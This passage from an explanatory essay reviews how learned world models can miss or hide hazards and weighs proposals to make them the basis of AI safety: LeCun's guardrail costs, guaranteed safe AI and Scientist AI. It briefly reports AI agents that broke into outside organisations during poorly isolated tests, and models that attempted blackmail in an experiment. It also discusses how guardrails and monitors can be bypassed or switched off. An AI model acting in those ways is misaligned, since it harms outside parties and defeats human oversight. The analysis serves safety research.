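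A stronger penalty also rules out good plans. Suppose a new ramp has a true risk of 1%, but the model's predictions for it have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With λ = 2, the ramp gets a risk score of about 7%, so the robot avoids it and never collects the data that would show it is safe. Wang and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can have this effect. They describe a later method, COPlanner, that penalises uncertainty in rollouts but encourages exploration in the real environment. Such exploration is risky for a robot near a staircase, though it is fine in a game.

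According to Wang and colleagues, the results for MOPO and MOReL measure how well agents perform their tasks. They don't show that the agents are physically safe or that a given log contains the rare hazards that matter.

### Finding the edge of a model's knowledge

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) discard unreliable rollouts instead of penalising them. In one example, the model predicted a reward of 1.24 for the first simulated frame, when the real reward was 1.11. Six frames later, it predicted 0.34 when the real reward was 1.64. They aim to detect when a rollout has become this inaccurate without knowing the real rewards.

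Five small networks added to DreamerV3 each predict the code of the next image. Wide disagreement among them suggests that the model has too little relevant data. Disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so the program compares the disagreement at each step with the average for that depth. It flags steps more than two standard deviations above the average and discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged. The program also uses disagreement as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

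The researchers tested the agent on a motorway in a driving simulator, after 100,000 training steps.

| Agent | Reward | Distance | Crash intensity | Average braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 m | 2,449 | 1.29% |
| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 m | 3,064 | 0.42% |

The new agent earned more reward and drove 28% farther, but its crash intensity was 25% higher. If crash intensity adds up over a trip, it hardly changed per metre driven. Liu and colleagues take the reduced steering and braking as a sign of a more stable and efficient policy, but the car may sometimes have failed to brake when it should have.

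Discarding a rollout keeps bad predictions out of training, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid the place where the predictions went wrong. The exploration bonus even rewards the agent for going there. A short danger can also get past the filter. The program discards a 16-step rollout if four steps are flagged as uncertain, so a rollout with three uncertain steps at the end stays in. At ten decisions a second, the robot can slide nearly half a metre in three steps.

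### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Measures of disagreement, including UNISafe's uncertainty threshold, miss any mistake that all the networks share. Checking confidence against results can miss such mistakes too. Suppose the model makes 100,000 predictions that the robot will keep its grip, each with 99.9% confidence, and 100 of them are wrong. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But if all 100 errors are among 200 predictions about wet tiles, the model is wrong half the time there. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking confidence separately for each hazard and for each distance into the future.

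In some research, better-calibrated uncertainty estimates improved planning. But the paper on the COMBO method reports that explicit uncertainty estimates were sometimes unreliable enough to make an agent perform worse. A penalty based on an unreliable estimate can push the agent away from safe actions and leave dangerous ones unpenalised.

### Hazards that never enter a rollout

Even an agent that never exploits its model can't rehearse a danger that the model leaves out. Rare events can disappear because of the way a model learns. Suppose the robot stops without sliding 19 times out of 20 and slides 100 centimetres the other time. A model trained to predict a single number with the least squared error will predict a slide of 5 centimetres, which never happens and looks harmless. A model that can predict several separate outcomes avoids this, which is one reason Ha and Schmidhuber used one.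 But their test at τ = 0.1 shows that changing one setting can stop even such a model from producing a danger that was in its data.

Models also lose information about things they have already seen. In a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber removed the controller's access to the model's hidden state and left it only the code for the current image. Its average score fell from 906 to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. The hidden state contains both memory and information about what is likely to happen next, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing each.

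A robot may trip over a cable if its model drops the cable once it is out of view, and it makes a needless detour if its model still includes a cable that someone has removed. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant but predictable backgrounds took up a visual model's capacity. A looping advertisement on a lobby screen could have the same effect. Training a model to leave out whatever doesn't affect reward can help, but such a model, including MuZero's, may also lose details that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues found little direct research on how lost or outdated information in a world model leads to harm.

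Realistic video can hide errors of physics. In robot testing, for example, Veo invented objects and had trouble with contact. The usual measures of video quality compare a prediction with the one future that actually happened, but planning also requires predictions of what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the action and checking whether the prediction changes correctly. If the predicted video shows the robot stopping short of the stairs whether or not it brakes, the model fails to account for braking, even if every frame looks perfect.

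Lambert and colleagues (2020) showed that such a fault can go undetected, in a controlled experiment that Wang and colleagues describe. They altered the last layer of a model of a cart that balances a pole, aiming to make control worse without making the model's predictions of recorded data less accurate. Control became much worse but the standard measure of accuracy did not, so checking the model only against recordings would have missed the fault. People can also cause errors in a world model deliberately, by tampering with its training data or its observations.

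### When a safety filter hides the danger

A working safety filter can make a world model less accurate. Suppose the robot's policy proposes taking the wet corner at full speed, but the filter brakes and the robot stops safely. If the log pairs the proposed action with the result, it will record full speed as leading to a safe stop. A world model trained on many such records will predict that speeding there is safe, and each time the filter saves the robot, it adds another misleading record.

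Wang and colleagues recommend recording what the robot actually did if the model is supposed to predict the physical world. A developer can instead model the robot and its filter as one system, in which a full-speed command leads to a safe stop. But that model becomes dangerous if someone removes the filter, changes its settings or uses the model to test a robot without one. The survey cites Recovery RL, a simulated experiment in which the way the log recorded such interventions affected what the policy learned. The experiment did not test whether a world model trained on bad records causes physical harm.

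### From a wrong prediction to real harm

*Towards Safe World Models*, the October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, covers 163 works. It distinguishes evidence about a model's predictions, the plans it leads to, what an agent then does, and how a system holds up over time in use. Many of the works demonstrate a failure in predictions or plans. Far fewer follow the failure through to an action and its consequences, though the survey gives no count. Wang and colleagues say their selection does not cover the whole field.

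The evidence often stops short of showing that a system would act safely, as with the driving model OccWorld. Its developers tested how well it predicted which space would be occupied, and they judged its planned routes by comparing them with recordings. According to the survey, this doesn't establish how safely a car would drive with the model. In another study, differences between predicted and actual motion revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but the study did not show that the aircraft could then recover in time.

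Research that starts with an accident can miss its cause. If a robot slips on a wet floor and falls down the stairs, investigators can't tell from the fall alone whether its model forgot the floor was wet, predicted too much grip, or gave a correct warning too late. They need a record of what the robot observed, what it predicted for each plan, which plan it chose and what its motors did. Without it, developers may retrain a model that was working and leave the fault in place.

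Wang and colleagues propose testing how well a world model's predictions support decisions. Researchers would evaluate the same plans in the world model and in an independent simulator or controlled test site, then measure how much worse the plan chosen using the model is than the best available plan. In the staircase example, the chosen plan has a 10% risk when a 6% route was available, a risk 4 percentage points higher than necessary. Average prediction error would not reveal this. The test would still miss a danger that the simulator also leaves out, and it can't help if none of the plans is safe.

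### Practice that was not sealed off

Rehearsal can also cause harm directly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI found the same month that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a supposedly isolated test. It published an account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An agent practising on a computer with internet access can damage outside systems, which a rollout inside a world model can't do, so such practice is harmless only if the computer is isolated.

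## Proposals to base AI safety on world models

Despite these failures, some researchers want world models to be the main safeguard for advanced AI. If a system predicts the results of an action before taking it, people or another program have a chance to stop the action. Researchers have proposed doing this check in the agent's own planner, through a mathematical proof, or with a separate system that has no goals.

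### Guardrails inside the planner

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design for agents that learn how the world works and plan by minimising costs. He calls the design *objective-driven*. LeCun described the agent as follows in a lecture at Brown University (2026).

1. **Perceive.** A network turns the sensor readings into a compact representation of the current state.
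2. **Predict.** The planner proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one.
3. **Score the task.** A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal.
4. **Score safety.** Guardrail costs measure harm or rule-breaking at each step along the way.
5. **Search.** The planner adjusts the actions to lower the costs, and the agent then starts to carry them out.

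In the simplest version, if s_t is the predicted state after t actions, the planner minimises

task cost(s_T) + guardrail cost(s_1) + … + guardrail cost(s_T).

Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast past the stairs and finish at the right door, with a task cost of 0 and guardrail costs of 5. If it goes round by the lift, it has no guardrail cost but finishes 8 metres short, for a task cost of 8. The route past the stairs has the lower total cost, just as three pieces of food outweighed a death in Lin's grid. LeCun's slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, but only a strict constraint, or a very heavy cost, would rule out that route.

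Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost with two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate harm, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule, and engineers fix it so that training can't change it. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun (2024) wants such systems to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is how developers usually teach language models to avoid harmful behaviour.

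For long tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. A person in a New York office who wants to reach Paris must get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires walking down to the street. Each level has its own guardrails. Plans at the higher levels can extend further ahead because they leave out detail, so a guardrail on "get to the airport" can't detect a hazard such as a broken stair.

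LeCun left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris in 2025. AMI Labs includes "controllable and safe" among its aims. His 2026 lecture presents several world models that researchers have already used for planning. One, DINO-WM, searches for actions whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal. Another, V-JEPA 2, learned from a million hours of video before researchers used it to control robots. Researchers have tested how well these systems plan toward a goal, but the lecture reports no test of guardrail costs. The nearest test is probably that of SafeDreamer, which also rejects plans with a high predicted cost but learned to predict cost from its own collisions.

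### A proof that the risk is small enough

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A *guaranteed safe* system would need three components:

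- A **world model** should include every effect of the system that matters for safety and, where it is uncertain, allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the delivery robot, it might require the chance of a fall to stay below one in a million per year.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

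A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even one that is extremely difficult to find, so people do not have to understand the proof or the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI only on mathematics and computer science to find the proofs, so that it would know little about the world it might otherwise try to influence.

People are hard to model accurately, so the world model can instead list everything a person might do, and the proof must hold in every case. This could have helped with the Waymo car that passed a school bus after a human assistant wrongly answered "No". If the model had allowed either answer, the proof would have failed, and the developers would have learned of the danger before any child was near the car.

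Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible components by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for world models runs from 0 to 5, with a trained simulator that nobody can interpret at level 1. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees.

Their position paper reports no experiments, but it cites narrow successes. For example, engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, and programs can translate some simple kinds of code with a proof that the translation is correct. Two methods from 2026, the RECREG filter and the planner in *Pixels to Proofs*, also combine a world model, a definition of harm and a limit on risk, but both are far from the full proposal. The planner gave only a weak guarantee in the rope task, and its learned world model would probably rank at level 1.

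### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI would need intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals to escape human control. They propose a *Scientist AI* that is highly intelligent but has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work on the project, describe the principle as separating understanding from preferences about how the world turns out.

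The Scientist AI's world model produces many theories that could explain the data. Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is, and every extra bit of description halves the weight. A second component, the inference machine, estimates the chance of harm by averaging over the theories:

P(harm) = Σ weight of theory × P(harm according to that theory).

Suppose two theories fit the robot's log equally well and disagree only about whether the glass panel in the landing will hold. If they are equally short, each has a weight of one half. If the robot would certainly fall through weak glass, the predicted risk of crossing is 50%. An ordinary network might settle on the theory that the glass will hold and confidently predict no risk.

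To act as a guardrail for another AI, the system would consider the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if the estimate is too high.

This averaging can underestimate hidden hazards, though, because it gives shorter theories more weight. "The floor is firm everywhere" is a shorter theory than "the floor is firm everywhere except at the glass". If the weak-glass theory is ten bits longer, it gets only 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The predicted risk is then about 0.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit lets the robot cross. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same penalty to keep hidden goals out of the theories, since ten bits of secret instructions would also reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. General knowledge about glass could correct the risk estimate for the robot, and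 a designer could set a stricter limit for fatal harm.

Several features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It is trained on fixed data, gets no reward for changing the world, and keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This matters for predictions such as election forecasts, which can change the result once people read them.

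LawZero, Bengio's organisation in Montreal, is developing the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the predictor with current assistants, which learn to please people and so to choose answers partly for their effects. LawZero has also published a formal safety case for one specific risk. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, the immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026), so the full system was still in development.

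In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar approach, which helped more reliably with office-style tasks than with household ones.

### How the proposals relate to the four conditions

| Condition | LeCun | Dalrymple and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent the hazard | Assumes that the learned model retains it | Demands a model that covers it, without a sure way to obtain one | Addresses it in part, by keeping several theories |
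| Reach it | Addresses it for the plans that the search tries | Addresses it for everything the model allows | Assumes that someone asks about the right action |
| Recognise it as harmful | Assumes that the fixed costs cover it | Assumes an adequate specification | Addresses it by considering several meanings of a rule |
| Change behaviour in time | Addresses it if the agent plans before acting | Addresses it by blocking unproved actions, but assumes a safe backup | Addresses it by blocking actions, but assumes the forecast comes in time |

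A proof covers every combination of conditions in the model, including rare, hazardous ones that sampled rollouts can miss. But no proposal can guarantee that its model contains a hazard that has left no trace in the data.

### What people can check in a model they can't read

The proposals share the argument that when a system makes an explicit prediction, people can inspect and test the prediction and veto the action before it happens. A policy that turns camera images directly into motor commands gives them no such opportunity.

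Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model may be easier to understand than a skilled policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although strong play requires a large neural network. An office building has no short set of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that only experience will show whether the world model or the policy is easier to understand in a given setting.

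This argument is harder to apply to the models LeCun prefers. He favours the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a compact representation of the next image instead of the image itself. This lets it ignore irrelevant or unpredictable details, such as noise. In his 2026 lecture, LeCun says that world models should not be simulators or video generators. But an engineer inspecting the robot's plan would then see a list of numbers instead of a picture of the robot at the foot of the stairs. Wang and colleagues warn that information about hazards can be difficult to audit in such models.

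A program can still veto actions based on such predictions. The latent safety filter did this with the bag of sweets, using a trained spill detector. Engineers can also test the predictions by waiting for the next real image, converting it into a code and comparing the two codes. However, if the codes leave out water on the floor, the predicted and real codes can match even when the robot is about to slip on it.

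In the extreme case, called *collapse*, a model gives every image the same code, so its predictions are always correct but useless. JEPA developers prevent this with training methods that make the codes carry more information, but those methods don't ensure that the codes include a detail such as a thin film of water. SafeDreamer failed to reduce safety violations when its model did not reconstruct images, although JEPA's different training might avoid that problem.

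Compact models therefore weaken the inspection part of the argument most. A trained detector finds only the kinds of harm that someone has labelled, while a person watching a video can notice an unexpected one, such as the robot in Veo's videos reaching for a banana instead of a brush.

Bengio and colleagues want theories written in ordinary or formal language, but they concede that the inference machine will often reach answers nobody can fully explain. They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a splash by intuition. Users could keep asking for more detailed explanations. A more modest approach lets people correct a model in words. An engineer might tell the robot that the landing is slippery when wet. CHAI's *Language-Guided World Models* (2024) describes models that simulate an environment after reading a description of it, so that one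 correction can change an agent's behaviour in several tasks.

### Defining harm

Harm is easier to recognise than to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler definition may fail once a system optimises for it. If a robot's safety specification counts only contact with a person as harm, the robot may block a fire exit.

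Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety must somehow specify what a system should do. They suggest starting with narrow tasks, where definitions are manageable, and using AI to find cases in which two proposed definitions disagree. One example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Their argument is convincing for narrow tools but less helpful for a general assistant.

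Another difficulty with LeCun's fixed costs is that engineers must write them before the agent has learned to represent the states they refer to. Engineers can fix a limit on motor temperature, which a sensor measures directly. But to fix a cost for frightening a child, they would need a network that recognises frightened children, and that network could be badly trained even if nobody changes the cost.

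Bengio and colleagues allow for more than one definition. Suppose a rule requires the robot to keep a safe distance from people, and the system assigns a 10% probability to this meaning two metres rather than one. A route that passes someone at 1.5 metres then has at least a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and a guardrail with a 1% limit rejects it. However, a vague enough rule could leave the robot with no permitted route.

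### Whether the model can be good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, in response to possible doubts that anyone can model an open-ended world accurately enough, that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. If the chance of a model error is at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the guarantee weakens as plans get longer.

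A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour day. For a 99% guarantee over that day, ε must be below about one in 29 million. The guarantee also requires showing that ε is that small, which is difficult for situations nobody has observed.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because an agent with a harmful plan needs to predict only what matters for its goal, while a verifier must account for every effect that might hurt someone. Much harm also requires no elaborate plan, as with the cars that passed stopped school buses.

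Proponents' strongest reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. For example, if a robot's model included the assumption "all tiles are dry", an outside engineer who read it could object before anyone relied on a safety proof based on it.

If nobody objects to an error in the world model, the safety proof remains valid in the model, but the robot may still slide down the stairs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a backup controller when they differ. This works if the robot meets its first wet tile in the middle of a corridor, but the switch comes too late if the first sign of error is a loss of grip at the top of the stairs.

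### Foresight for harmful purposes

A model that predicts harm accurately can also help someone cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that uses knowledge of molecules and disease to reject orders for dangerous DNA. The same knowledge could help an attacker choose what to order.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or propaganda. They also acknowledge that people could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The combined system would then pursue the user's goal, even though the predictor would still have no goals of its own.

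The Scientist AI proposal would have another copy of the system judge each question and answer, and withhold answers that are too dangerous. It also calls for laws and international treaties, on the grounds that technical measures are not enough. A guardrail restrains outside users but not an owner who can switch it off. LeCun's guardrails have the same limit, because the people who control the code can change a cost function even if training can't.

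Removing the predictor's goals still has some value. The models that attempted blackmail in Anthropic's experiment used foresight to pursue their own aims, and a predictor without goals would have no reason to do so. People could misuse such a predictor, however, and better foresight can make that misuse worse.

### Acting without consulting the model

Planning takes time, so an agent may learn to do without it. LeCun (2022) describes "compiling" plans into a policy, where the agent plans its actions and then trains a policy to produce the same actions directly. The policy can provide a starting point for further planning, or it can act alone. If it acts alone, nothing checks its actions against the guardrails.

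If the policy copies the planner correctly in 99.9% of its decisions and makes ten decisions a second, it departs from the planner's choice about once every 100 seconds. Most of these departures will be harmless, but they are probably more common in unfamiliar situations, where the robot most needs its guardrails. In his 2026 lecture, LeCun recommends planning over reinforcement learning and would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic after a plan fails. This reduces the problem only if the agent still plans when it has little time.

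An external check avoids the problem in principle, because it examines every proposed action however the agent chose it. But the check must also be fast. Bengio and colleagues can't average over every theory for each question, so they train the inference machine to estimate the answer, and its estimate may differ from what the theories imply. They suggest spending more computation on difficult questions and calculating a range for each estimate. If an action's estimated risk is 0.5% but could be as high as 3%, a guardrail that applies a 1% limit to the top of the range would block it.
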